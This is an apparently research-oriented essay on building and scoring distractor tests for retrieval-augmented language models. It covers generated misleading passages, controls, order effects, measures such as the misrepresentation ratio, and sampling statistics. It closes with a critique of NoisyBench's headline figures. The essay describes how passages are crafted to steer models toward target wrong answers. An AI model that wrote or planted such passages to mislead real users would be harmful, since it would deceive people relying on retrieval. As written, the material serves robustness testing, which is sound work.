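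Such strict rules make the test easier, since the sentences contain no wrong figure to copy and "elsewhere" is a strong hint to ignore what follows. Even so, when Qwen3-4B reasoned without tools, the parallel-entity sentences lowered its accuracy from 91.0% on the original problems to 81.4%. General background sentences lowered it to 86.8%, so a little under half of the drop may come from adding any text on the topic.

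### Style, length and authorship

Words that every distractor must contain also make distractors easy to recognise. A model trained on these examples could learn to skip sentences containing "elsewhere", much as Jia and Liang's retrained model learned to skip the last sentence. Looser prompts also produce recognisable wording, such as openings rarely found in encyclopedia passages. Wu and colleagues' story about Erving begins "There's an interesting anecdote", and their story about Alfred Jefferis Turner begins "An anecdote often shared among historians of science".

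To measure how well style identifies the generated passages, a tester can hide the questions and ask a person or a model to sort the passages into generated and retrieved. If the sorting is much better than chance, the generator should also rewrite the gold passages and some harmless ones, so that a generated style no longer marks a passage as a distractor.

Length can also be a cue. Bhuiya and colleagues' false paragraphs averaged 81.2 words and the original ones 95.95, so extra length did not cause the models' losses. But these averages don't show how much the lengths varied. The researchers requested paragraphs of 75 to 100 words, so the generated paragraphs probably vary less in length than Wikipedia's.

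Huang, Bi and colleagues found that some retrievers prefer machine-written text. Such a retriever could rank a generated distractor above a human-written gold passage because of its wording alone. The model that reads the passages may have a similar preference, which needs a separate test. The tester can have a language model paraphrase retrieved distractors and the gold passages, then try each version of the distractor with each version of the gold passage. If the distractor misleads the model more often when it is the only paraphrased passage, wording explains part of the effect.

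The model that writes the passages is sometimes also one of the models under test. It might be misled less often because it recognises its own phrasing, or more often because it rates its own claims as more plausible. The false chains that GPT-4 wrote for Bhuiya and colleagues misled GPT-4 too. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the passages for Wu and colleagues, and was misled by them less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo was but more often than Gemini Pro was. Neither study compared these passages with another writer's, so neither shows whether a model responds differently to its own passages. Amiraz and colleagues avoid the problem by having Claude write the passages and testing only Llama, Falcon and Qwen models. If the model that writes the passages must also be tested, a second model can write half of them.

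### Invented claims about real people

Wu and colleagues have published their data, and Julius Erving is a living person. A made-up story about a gift at a charity event does him no harm, but the same question sets also ask about people's spouses, children and religion. An invented passage on one of those subjects could be hurtful or defamatory, and once it is online, a search system may retrieve it as fact.

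Invented details can also weaken the test. In the story about Alfred Jefferis Turner, he meets the botanist Dawson Turner, who died in 1858, three years before Alfred was born. A model that knows the dates has good reason to dismiss the whole passage, so its success would be weak evidence that it can recognise irrelevance.

Bhuiya and colleagues told GPT-4 not to refer to anyone in real life, although the hockey team in their example is real. Sutradhar and colleagues invented all the employees. But a model has no answer from memory about an invented subject, so the test cannot measure whether the model abandons that answer. Testers who need real subjects can choose people who died long ago, leave out sensitive relations and keep the invented episodes trivial. The note that marks a passage as invented should include an unusual string of characters so that developers can filter the data out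 of training sets.

### Misleading documents that people wrote

Another option is to collect existing passages instead of generating them. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) object that researchers often create noise by swapping one fact for another, such as a new figure for the worldwide earnings of *Titanic*. Such a change would probably mislead a person too. Their collection, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with true-or-false verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and 16,331 related documents from Reddit. These documents seldom state outright falsehoods. In one case, a model reversed a correct verdict because it missed that the claim was about 2010 and the post was about the start of the COVID pandemic.

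The researchers had GPT-4 judge each claim with a single document in the prompt. They labelled the document as supporting if the verdict was right, misleading if it was wrong, and unrelated if GPT-4 classified it as unrelated. Misleading documents made up 11.1% of the collection.

This method is flawed because GPT-4 might have misjudged a claim even without the document. GPT-4o, a later version, judged only 67.3% of the claims correctly without documents. Comparing GPT-4's verdicts with and without each document would have separated the document's effect from mistakes GPT-4 would have made anyway. The label also does not distinguish false documents from true but irrelevant ones, so someone who wants only distractors would still have to sort them.

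However, the labels do not seem to be specific to GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash relabelled a subset, and their agreement with GPT-4 on the supporting and misleading labels was 0.79 and 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

All eight models that Zeng and colleagues tested did worse with retrieved documents than without them. One document from an ordinary search lowered accuracy by between 1 and 5 percentage points. When the researchers supplied only misleading documents, accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Selection explains much of this result, because documents were classed as misleading if they had accompanied a wrong verdict. The ordinary search is closer to real use, although it covered only Reddit, and few working systems would be so limited.

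The researchers also gave 64 claims to four people, with and without the documents. The two with only basic political knowledge did better with the documents, and the two with doctoral-level expertise in related fields did well either way, while the models did worse. This comparison is missing from Bhuiya and colleagues' user study, but four people are too few for a firm conclusion.

Naturally occurring misleading passages don't have a generator's style or contain claims the tester invented, but the tester can't control the target wrong answer or the kind of link to it. They are therefore a sensible second test. If models rank in much the same order on natural and generated passages, the generated ones probably measure a real difference between models.

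### Checklist

1. List every accepted form of the correct answer. Search each passage for them, then run an entailment model with the correct answer in the hypothesis. Discard any passage that gives the answer away.
2. Run the entailment model again with the target wrong answer. Move passages that state or presuppose it to a separate test of misinformation.
3. Compare each passage with the full gold passage. Ask whether both can be true, and whether the new passage would add to a list, change a total or replace a latest figure.
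4. Ask what the question refers to, with and without the distractor. If the replies differ, add a date or description and generate the passages again.
5. Have people read everything the automatic checks reject, plus a random sample of what they accept. Read all the passages of any type that shows more than an occasional fault.
6. Have people answer a sample of the questions both with and without the distractors, using different people for the two versions.
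7. Compare the length and style of distractors and gold passages. If they are easy to tell apart, rewrite both with the same model.
8. Use one model to write the passages, another to check them, and neither as a test subject. If that is impossible, report results for the writer separately.
9. Look up invented names and dates. Remove sensitive claims about real people and label the rest as fiction.
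10. Publish the number of passages discarded at each step, with examples, so that readers can judge how strict the checks were.

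## Running the test and scoring the answers

### Recording the memory answer

The tester needs the model's memory answer before showing it any passage. Wu and colleagues took their procedure from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, who studied how models respond to passages that contradict what they know. It has four steps:

1. Ask the question with no passages, and have the model give an answer and a paragraph of supporting background.
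2. Discard the question if the model replies that it does not know.
3. Run an entailment model to check that the background supports the answer.
4. Show the model its own background as the only passage and ask again. Discard the question if the answer changes.

Xie and colleagues read 200 cases and found that the entailment model was right in 99% of them. In the last step, the eight models they tested changed their answers on 2.3% to 16.6% of PopQA questions.

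The test counts answers that survive as firm beliefs, but passing the last step is weak evidence of firmness, because a model that copies whatever it reads would pass even if it had just made up the background it was given. A more direct check is to ask the question several times without passages, in slightly different words. This also shows whether the misleading passages mostly change answers that were already unstable.

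These checks are why Wu and colleagues' question sets differ between models. The full counts are:

| Model | PopQA (of 11,234) | EntityQuestions (of 13,380) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8,457 (75%) | 9,953 (74%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6,487 (58%) | 9,346 (70%) |
| Llama2-7B | 6,246 (56%) | 10,760 (80%) |
| Gemini Pro | 4,687 (42%) | 5,549 (41%) |

On PopQA, the sets for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro could share as few as 1,910 questions. The filter may also favour the model with the most questions removed, because the questions that remain are probably the easiest for it.

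### When the memory answer is wrong

These checks don't establish whether the memory answer is true. In Xie and colleagues' study, GPT-4 answered 50.8% of PopQA questions correctly from memory and 48.7% incorrectly. The researchers kept the wrong answers because the model had learned those too. Wu and colleagues followed this approach, so a large part of their test may start from wrong answers.

A model can answer wrongly and still count as undistracted, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did when asked who founded Åkerö Castle. The founder was Carl Gustaf Tessin, but the model's answer from memory was Axel Oxenstierna, a seventeenth-century chancellor of Sweden. Wu and colleagues put seven passages in the prompt: the model's own background passage about Oxenstierna, a gold passage giving Tessin as the correct answer, and five distractors connected with Carl Gustaf Wrangel. The options were the three names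 and "I'm not sure". GPT-3.5 Turbo chose Oxenstierna, which counts as undistracted because it did not choose Wrangel.

| Reply | Misled by the distractors | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Oxenstierna | No | No |
| Tessin | No | Yes |
| Wrangel | Yes | No |
| Not sure | Counted separately | No |

A switch from Oxenstierna to Wrangel would count as a success for the distractors but leave accuracy unchanged, since both answers are wrong.

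The options can also leave out the correct answer. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered from memory that Erving was born in East Meadow, its choices in the test were East Meadow, Baltimore and "I'm not sure". Even if the model had produced the correct answer, New York City, on the second attempt, it could not have chosen it. Testers should always include the correct answer among the options, and should report results separately for questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly from memory.

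### Choosing the controls

The basic control is the same question with no passage, and it must use the same format as the test. Wu and colleagues recorded the models' answers from memory as free text, then tested them with multiple choice, so the format changed along with the prompt. Llama2-7B chose the target wrong answer for 72.2% of PopQA questions even when the passage was unrelated. A multiple-choice run without passages would show how much of this rate comes from the options alone.

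An unrelated passage shows the effect of adding any text at all. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Intrusion Pathway* by recording how each addition to the prompt "The capital of Germany is" changed the model's raw score for "Berlin".

| Text before the prompt | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
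| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

In this example, a sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as a sentence naming the wrong capital, while a single stray word hardly changed it. An unrelated control should therefore be a full passage in ordinary prose. If the control were only a random word or two, the distractor's misleading content would seem to lower the score more than it does.

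Prompt length can also affect accuracy, at least when prompts are long. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the facts a model needed and the question. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce the original problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers hid the filler from the model but kept the same distance between the facts and the question.

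Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length was the cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, such as random words or numbers, it was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu hid the same text, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Liu attributes this drop to gaps in the prompt unlike anything in the model's training. On exam questions, about 4,000 tokens of blank space also lowered the same model's accuracy, from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

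These results show that hidden text and blank space are poor controls, but they come from small models and a simple task, so they do not prove that length is harmless in general. Liu's results also depend on the content of the surrounding statements. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, statements about the codes of other things did little to lower performance. Nearly all the drop came from statements giving a different code for the river, which a distractor test would exclude because they state a wrong answer.

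In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse with more documents even when the prompt length and the position of the relevant text stayed the same.

The closest control for a distractor is another passage of the same length, in the same place and about the same subject, that doesn't contain the target wrong answer. For the Baltimore paragraph, it could be a paragraph about Erving's style of play. If the model answers "Baltimore" more often after reading the distractor than after reading the control, neither length nor topic explains the difference.

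Deleting distractors is a less reliable comparison because it also shortens the prompt. Gao and colleagues removed hard distractors from one set of prompts and random Wikipedia passages from another, starting at 131,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both sets as the prompts shrank to about 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors helped more than removing random text only when almost no hard distractors remained.

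### Order

A model may favour the passage nearest the question or the one at the start. With one gold passage and one distractor, the tester can run both orders and average the results, as Amiraz and colleagues did. Four passages have 24 possible orders, so most researchers shuffle them. The tester should save the shuffled order and use it for every model.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured the effect of order directly. They gave each model the same documents in the search system's order, in reverse, and in the order a reranker chose. The score for each question is

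order robustness = 1 − 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results across the three orders. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a question scores 1 when all three results agree and about 0.06 when one differs. The average is therefore close to the share of questions for which order made no difference. A model that is wrong in every order also scores 1, so the figure means little without the accuracy beside it.

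### The mix of relevant and irrelevant text

Wu and colleagues varied the number of distractors with and without a relevant passage. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the target wrong answer.

| Passages in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo, PopQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo, EntityQuestions | Llama2-7B, PopQA | Llama2-7B, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 distractor | 22.5 | 11.9 | 83.5 | 68.4 |
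| 3 distractors | 27.4 | 11.8 | 91.1 | 77.9 |
| 1 distractor, 1 relevant | 1.7 | 0.9 | 11.8 | 7.2 |
| 3 distractors, 1 relevant | 5.5 | 1.6 | 42.4 | 28.4 |

The paper concludes that models are more easily distracted as the number of distractors grows. This holds in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo on EntityQuestions with no relevant passage, where adding two more distractors made no difference.

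The single distractor was the one with the highest similarity score. The set of three added two distractors of different types, so it was more varied and longer as well as larger. All three named the same wrong answer, which a reader might take for agreement between sources. Using three distractors with different wrong answers would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of extra text.

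The relevant passage seems to offer strong protection, but the model itself had written it as background at the memory stage, and it supported the memory answer whether or not that answer was true. Xie and colleagues found that models tend to keep their memory answers when the prompt contains evidence on both sides. A gold passage that contradicts a wrong memory answer might protect the model less, as the Åkerö Castle question suggests.

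To measure how unevenly hard distractors do harm in very long prompts, Gao and colleagues used a drop ratio, the part of the total loss that occurs by the time a tenth of the surrounding passages are hard distractors:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If every distractor did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. With 128,000 tokens of PopQA passages and simple filler, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 92.0% with no hard distractors, 78.5% when a tenth of the passages were hard, and 75.0% when all of them were. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with a tenth and 17 points with all, so the ratio is 0.79. On the other three question collections, it was between 0.58 and 1.02.

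Gao and colleagues explain this by attention, the weights a model gives to the earlier words when it produces the next one. The weights add up to one, so text that attracts attention takes it from the gold passage. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that look up information, a token in a hard distractor contributed on average about 340 times as much to this competition as a token of simple filler. If a share p of the surrounding text is hard, its share of the attention going to distractors is

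340p / (340p + 1 − p)

This share is already 97% when p is 0.1, so replacing the remaining filler with hard distractors can't change it much, though it still increases the total competition.

The pattern is weaker in short prompts. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on PopQA was 96.0% whether none or a tenth of the distractors were hard, and fell to 89.0% when all of them were. The drop ratio for PopQA is therefore 0, and the ratios for the other three collections range from −0.08 to 0.46. These ratios are unstable because each divides one small difference by another, and each accuracy came from only 200 questions. A tester working with short prompts should still try several proportions of hard distractors, including a very small one, instead of assuming that accuracy falls in a straight line or drops suddenly.

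### Question format

Wu and colleagues also asked the same questions in three formats, with three distractors and one relevant passage in each prompt. In the true-or-false format, the model judged a statement such as "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore", and they counted the model as misled if it replied "true". The table again gives the percentage misled.

| Model and questions | Multiple choice | True or false | Free answer |
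|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, PopQA | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, EntityQuestions | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Llama2-7B, PopQA | 42.4 | 20.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama2-7B, EntityQuestions | 28.4 | 14.0 | 4.7 |

Models were misled least often when they answered freely. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the wrong answer among the multiple-choice options adds to the distraction. But on EntityQuestions, GPT-3.5 Turbo was misled more often when answering true-or-false questions than multiple-choice ones.

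The formats also differ in how often a model would give the target wrong answer without being misled by the passages. A model that guesses at random among three options picks it a third of the time, while a free-text guess is unlikely to match it. In the true-or-false version, a model that tends to answer "true" will appear misled by the passages. Asking it to judge the correct statement as well, and the false one without passages, would reveal this tendency.

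Free-form answers best suit a system that people question in their own words. Multiple choice is easier to score, and it prevents replies that name both answers, which is why Xie and colleagues used it. A tester who needs multiple choice for a large run can also ask a few hundred of the same questions in free form to see how much the rates differ.

### Four measures

Suppose a test has N questions. With the distractor in the prompt, the model gives the target wrong answer T times and says it is unsure U times. It answers C₀ questions correctly without the distractor and C₁ with it. L is the number of questions it answers correctly only without the distractor.

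| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Misrepresentation ratio | T / N |
| Uncertainty ratio | U / N |
| Accuracy drop | (C₀ − C₁) / N |
| Distraction rate | L / C₀ |

The misrepresentation ratio is the most specific measure because it counts only the error that the passage was built to cause. It therefore misses cases where the passage leads the model to a different wrong answer. If the model already gives the target answer from memory, the question must be excluded, because there is no switch to that answer to observe.

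The accuracy drop can understate how many answers a distractor changes, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. For example, a model might first answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a distractor added, it gets 100 of those wrong but gets 60 others right, either by luck or because the distractor clarifies what kind of answer is wanted. The accuracy drop is then 4 percentage points, while the distraction rate is 100/500, or 20%.

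Cao and colleagues use the no-degradation rate, which makes the same result sound better. It is the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the answer without them. In this example it would be 90%, because the answers to the 500 questions the model first got wrong cannot get worse. A model that got every question wrong without passages would score 100%. With ordinary search results, all eleven models they tested scored above 75% on this and their other measures, but a score of 75% is not comparable with a distraction rate of 25%.

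Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, used the distraction rate on multiple-choice questions about 2,135 companies. To distract a model from a question about Apple, for instance, they might show it the opening of the Wikipedia article on Johnson & Johnson. Their results show how guessing can inflate the rate. A model that guessed afresh each time among the four options would lose three quarters of its correct answers even if the passages had no effect. On questions about founding years, LLaMA-8B's accuracy without passages was 24% to 35% across groups of companies, compared with 25% for guessing, and its distraction rate was 39% to 76%.

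The tester can ask each question twice without a passage and calculate the share of correct answers that become wrong in the second run. If the model loses 30% of its correct answers when nothing has changed, only a loss well above 30% with the misleading passage is evidence of distraction. Alternatively, the tester can count a question as known only if the model answers it correctly several times in a row.

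The tester also has to decide whether a change from a correct answer to "not sure" counts as a loss. Havaldar and Santus did not offer a "not sure" option. In a medical or legal system, an unnecessary "not sure" may do far less harm than a confident wrong answer, so it is best to report changes to "not sure" separately from changes to a wrong answer.

### A worked calculation

The misrepresentation ratio depends on how often a model is unsure. On PopQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratio rose from 5.5% with an unrelated passage to 22.5% with a related one, which looks like a fourfold increase in distraction. Over the same change, its uncertainty ratio fell from 72.3% to 28.3%. The only other option was the memory answer, so the results for every 1,000 questions work out as follows:

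| Reply | Unrelated passage | Related passage |
|---|---|---|
| Target wrong answer | 55 | 225 |
| Not sure | 723 | 283 |
| Memory answer | 222 | 492 |

With the related passage, the model gave the target wrong answer more often, but it also kept its memory answer more than twice as often. To see how often it was misled when it gave a definite answer, divide the misrepresentation ratio by the share of replies that were not "unsure":

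- Unrelated passage: 5.5 / (100 − 72.3) = 19.9%
- Related passage: 22.5 / (100 − 28.3) = 31.4%

The increase is still substantial, but it is about 1.6-fold instead of fourfold. The same adjustment reverses the order of two models. With related passages, Gemini Pro's misrepresentation ratio on PopQA was 10.3% and GPT-4 Turbo's was 15.0%. Among definite answers, Gemini Pro's ratio is 18.8% and GPT-4 Turbo's is 16.5%.

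This calculation resembles the memorization ratio that Xie and colleagues used, which is the share of definite answers that match the model's memory. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a definite answer to 277 questions in the first column and 717 in the second, and these sets may differ in difficulty. Neither percentage can replace the three counts, which a tester should always publish.

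A model that answers "not sure" may also be describing the passage rather than its own knowledge. Wu and colleagues read GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to 100 EntityQuestions questions with unrelated passages. It chose the unsure option 73 times, and in 57 of those it explained that the passage gave no details about the question. Those explanations were accurate, but the model may still have known the answers. The prompt told it to use both the given information and its own knowledge, without saying what to do when only one of them helped. An instruction such as "if the passages do not help, answer from memory" would remove much of this ambiguity.

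### Sampling error and paired comparison

A rate from a sample of questions is uncertain. For a rate p measured on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the true rate usually lies within about two standard errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 22.5% on 6,487 PopQA questions has a standard error of 0.5 points. Its rise to 27.4% with three distractors is therefore too large to be chance, while the difference between 11.9% and 11.8% on EntityQuestions is negligible. With only 200 questions, the standard error of a 22.5% rate would be 3 points.

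The formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. Some distraction rates in Havaldar and Santus appear as 0.00 ± 0.00, which wrongly suggests certainty. The Wilson interval, which Liu uses, avoids this problem. If a model is distracted on none of 50 questions, the interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

Because a distractor test asks the same questions twice, comparing the two answers to each question is more informative than comparing two averages. McNemar's test, also used by Liu, does this by ignoring the questions whose result stayed the same. If b questions went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

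(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose a model loses 60 of 1,000 questions and gains 40. Its accuracy drops by 2 points and the statistic is 4, which is only just above the threshold. If it loses 20 and gains none, the drop is the same but the statistic is 20, because all the changes are in one direction.

These formulas treat the questions as independent, which is not quite true when hundreds share a template. A model may misread every question about record labels in the same way. Reporting the results for each relation shows whether a single relation causes most of the effect.

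### Grading the answers

The simplest way to grade free-form answers is to search each reply for the correct answer. Gao and colleagues found that this marked 36 of 200 HotpotQA replies wrong when they were right, because the model had written "three" for "3" or used another form of a name. The search can also accept a wrong reply. If the correct answer is "Baltimore", it would accept "He was born in New York City, not Baltimore".

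Most researchers now use a language model to grade the answers. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, checked 400 of its decisions by hand, and found 17 correct answers that it had marked wrong. Cao and colleagues first searched each reply for the correct answer and, if they did not find it, took a majority vote among three models from different companies. Searching first saves money, but a reply that mentions the correct answer only to reject it would be marked correct.

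Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo match each free answer to one of the options. Three of the researchers labelled 300 random cases, and the model's labels matched their majority label 97% of the time, which means about nine errors. With a sample of this size, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 94% to 98%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's misrepresentation ratio in free answers was 2.7% on PopQA and 0.6% on EntityQuestions. If a fifth of the grading errors turned a harmless reply into a misled one, they would account for all of the 0.6%. Grading errors are much less likely to explain Llama2-7B's ratio of 14.1%.

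When the rate is this low, an overall agreement figure is not enough. The tester should read every reply that the grader marked as misled, which is quick because there are few, and a random sample of the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo also graded its own answers, but a model from another company could have graded them instead.

The grader does not need to see the distractor, which might mislead it too. Gao and colleagues gave theirs only the question, the gold passage, the correct answer and the reply. For a distractor test, the grader also needs the memory answer and the target wrong answer, without being told which is which. It can then sort replies into five groups: correct, memory answer, target wrong answer, another wrong answer, or unsure. A reply may belong to two groups when the memory answer is correct. A reply that gives two rival answers needs a separate label.

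## What the tests have found

### Relatedness and error

Wu and colleagues tested four models widely used in 2023 and 2024. Each prompt contained one passage: an unrelated one, a partially related one, or whichever of the three generated passages Contriever scored highest. The table gives the misrepresentation ratio in percent. Figures in brackets exclude questions on which the model said it was unsure.

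| Model and questions | Unrelated | Partially related | Related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, PopQA | 8.2 (9.0) | 8.5 (10.0) | 15.0 (16.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, EntityQuestions | 4.9 (5.8) | 4.3 (4.9) | 10.2 (11.4) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, PopQA | 5.5 (19.9) | 10.0 (24.5) | 22.5 (31.4) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, EntityQuestions | 3.6 (10.6) | 5.0 (8.0) | 11.9 (16.2) |
| Gemini Pro, PopQA | 5.3 (20.5) | 5.9 (14.3) | 10.3 (18.8) |
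| Gemini Pro, EntityQuestions | 3.3 (17.1) | 4.1 (8.4) | 9.5 (18.2) |
| Llama2-7B, PopQA | 72.2 (76.5) | 85.1 (85.9) | 83.5 (84.3) |
| Llama2-7B, EntityQuestions | 57.3 (61.0) | 62.3 (63.4) | 68.4 (68.9) |

Related passages misled all four models more often than unrelated ones, on both sets of questions. There is weaker evidence that partially related passages fall in between, as they do in six of the eight rows. The exceptions are Llama2-7B on PopQA, where partially related passages misled it most, and GPT-4 Turbo on EntityQuestions, where they misled it least. In four rows, the first two columns differ by less than a point.

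The ranking weakens further when unsure replies are left out. It then holds in only three rows, and in four the partially related passage misled the model least. The bracketed figures also can't be compared fairly across columns, because each column covers different questions. For example, Gemini Pro gave a definite answer to only about a quarter of the PopQA questions when the passage was unrelated.

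Under both ways of counting, the generated passages misled the model more often than the partially related Wikipedia text in seven of the eight rows. The Wikipedia text names the same subject and wrong answer without connecting them, so the connection that GPT-4 Turbo wrote probably matters more than the shared topic. The Llama2-7B results provide little evidence about this, because the model chose the target wrong answer for 57% to 85% of questions whatever the passage, so relatedness could make little difference.

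In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro most often responded to an unrelated passage by saying they were unsure. They did so on 66% to 81% of the questions, although they had answered all of them from memory. GPT-4 Turbo did so on only 9% to 16%. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) found the same behavior in small open models. When an unrelated English paragraph from Wikipedia preceded the question, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 80.6% of the time, Mistral-7B 86.0% and Qwen-2.5-3B 99.8%. The researchers suggest that the models treated the task as a reading comprehension exercise and declined because the paragraph did not contain the answer.

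### How NoisyBench was built

The broadest test so far is NoisyBench, which *Lost in the Noise* introduced in January 2026. It covers seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The 2,766 questions come from eleven existing datasets in four groups:

- Question answering with documents: *SealQA*, MultihopRAG and Musique.
- Reasoning: BBEH-Mini (logic), AIME25 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (science).
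- Alignment: two sets of questions about a model's self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ, a test of social bias.
- Tool use: the retail and airline tasks of TauBench, in which the model acts as a customer service agent.

Every model answered each question in four conditions: with no added text, after 100 random documents, after 20 random conversations between users and chatbots, and with a hard negative made for that question. Most of the added texts were longer than 12,000 tokens, so even the random conditions differ greatly from Wu and colleagues' single unrelated paragraph.

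NoisyBench's main text describes its hard negatives as generated, but according to the appendix, the three question-answering datasets already came with hard negatives, which the researchers used. The question-answering results therefore don't measure how models handle generated distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added text for most of the other datasets.

A language model then checked each hard negative twice, once for consistency with the question and once for hidden answers. The checks removed 2.7% of the questions, or roughly 77. This low figure is not reassuring, because the checks don't suit the material. Both prompts describe the distractor as an "incorrect option", and one has the model check whether it is the same type as the correct answer, for example whether both are dates. That check suits an exam option better than a document of several thousand words. Neither prompt has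 the model check directly whether the document gives a reader evidence for a different answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models tested, also regraded the replies that an automatic checker had marked wrong.

### The 80% figure

The abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, and the version listed for ICLR 2026 repeats the claim under a slightly different title. The figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives, a drop of 80.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest without added text, the corresponding drop was 38.3%.

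Both averages are harmonic means. To calculate one, divide the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A score near zero can dominate a harmonic mean because its reciprocal is very large. With hard negatives, the small model scored 0.8 on TauBench's retail tasks. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to about 0.49, so this one dataset accounts for 72% of the sum. When it is left out, hard negatives lower the harmonic mean by 51%. They lower the arithmetic mean of all eleven scores from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%.

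| Model | Fall in harmonic mean | Fall in arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 34% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81% | 45% |

The choice of average also inflates a second headline figure. The researchers report that random documents alone reduced the small model's performance by 64.2%, but its arithmetic mean fell by 25%. Every model's average score still fell by at least a fifth with hard negatives, a large effect on either measure if the distractors were valid.

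TauBench adds to the problem because a model gets credit only for succeeding in several attempts at the same task, so a modest loss of reliability per attempt becomes a large loss in the score. An agent that succeeds on 90% of single attempts will succeed four times in a row only 66% of the time. All seven models lost more than half of their retail score with hard negatives. In the printed airline example, the distractor also adds details to the customer's own instructions, such as the customer's uncertainty about whether a payment card qualifies for a free bag. It is not obvious that an agent responding to such a remark has been distracted.

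### The question-answering tasks

The next table gives the average score on the three question-answering datasets alone.

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 58.1 |
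| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.8 | 58.1 | 59.5 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 58.4 | 55.5 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 18.4 |

For six of the seven models, hard negatives did more harm than either kind of random text, in line with Wu and colleagues' main result. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose score on MultihopRAG dropped from 70.0 to 41.0 with random documents but only to 63.3 with hard negatives.

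Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MultihopRAG also fell from 84.0 to 33.0 with hard negatives, one of the most striking results in the study. For datasets without their own scoring rule, the researchers gave the model eight attempts at each question and counted it as correct if any attempt succeeded. If they applied that rule to MultihopRAG, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all eight attempts on about two thirds of the questions, which occasional errors would not explain.

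One possible cause is that the distractors were invalid. The appendix prints no example from MultihopRAG, but it does print one from *SealQA*, for the question of who holds the record for the most Grammy awards for album of the year. The added text includes an online discussion that says Taylor Swift has the most wins, with four, and an encyclopedia-style passage that gives the record to the engineer Serban Ghenea, with five. The example does not mark where the distractor ends. If the distractor includes both texts, it contains the answer to the question. If the second text is the gold passage, the distractor flatly states a rival answer. In either case the distractor would fail the test of irrelevance, and a model that answered "Taylor Swift" would simply have trusted a source it was given.

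Similar passages in MultihopRAG could account for some of the fall there. They could also produce an uneven pattern across models, since some models trust false statements more than others do. The actual pattern is very uneven:

| Model | MultihopRAG, no added text | MultihopRAG, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.8 | 29.0 |
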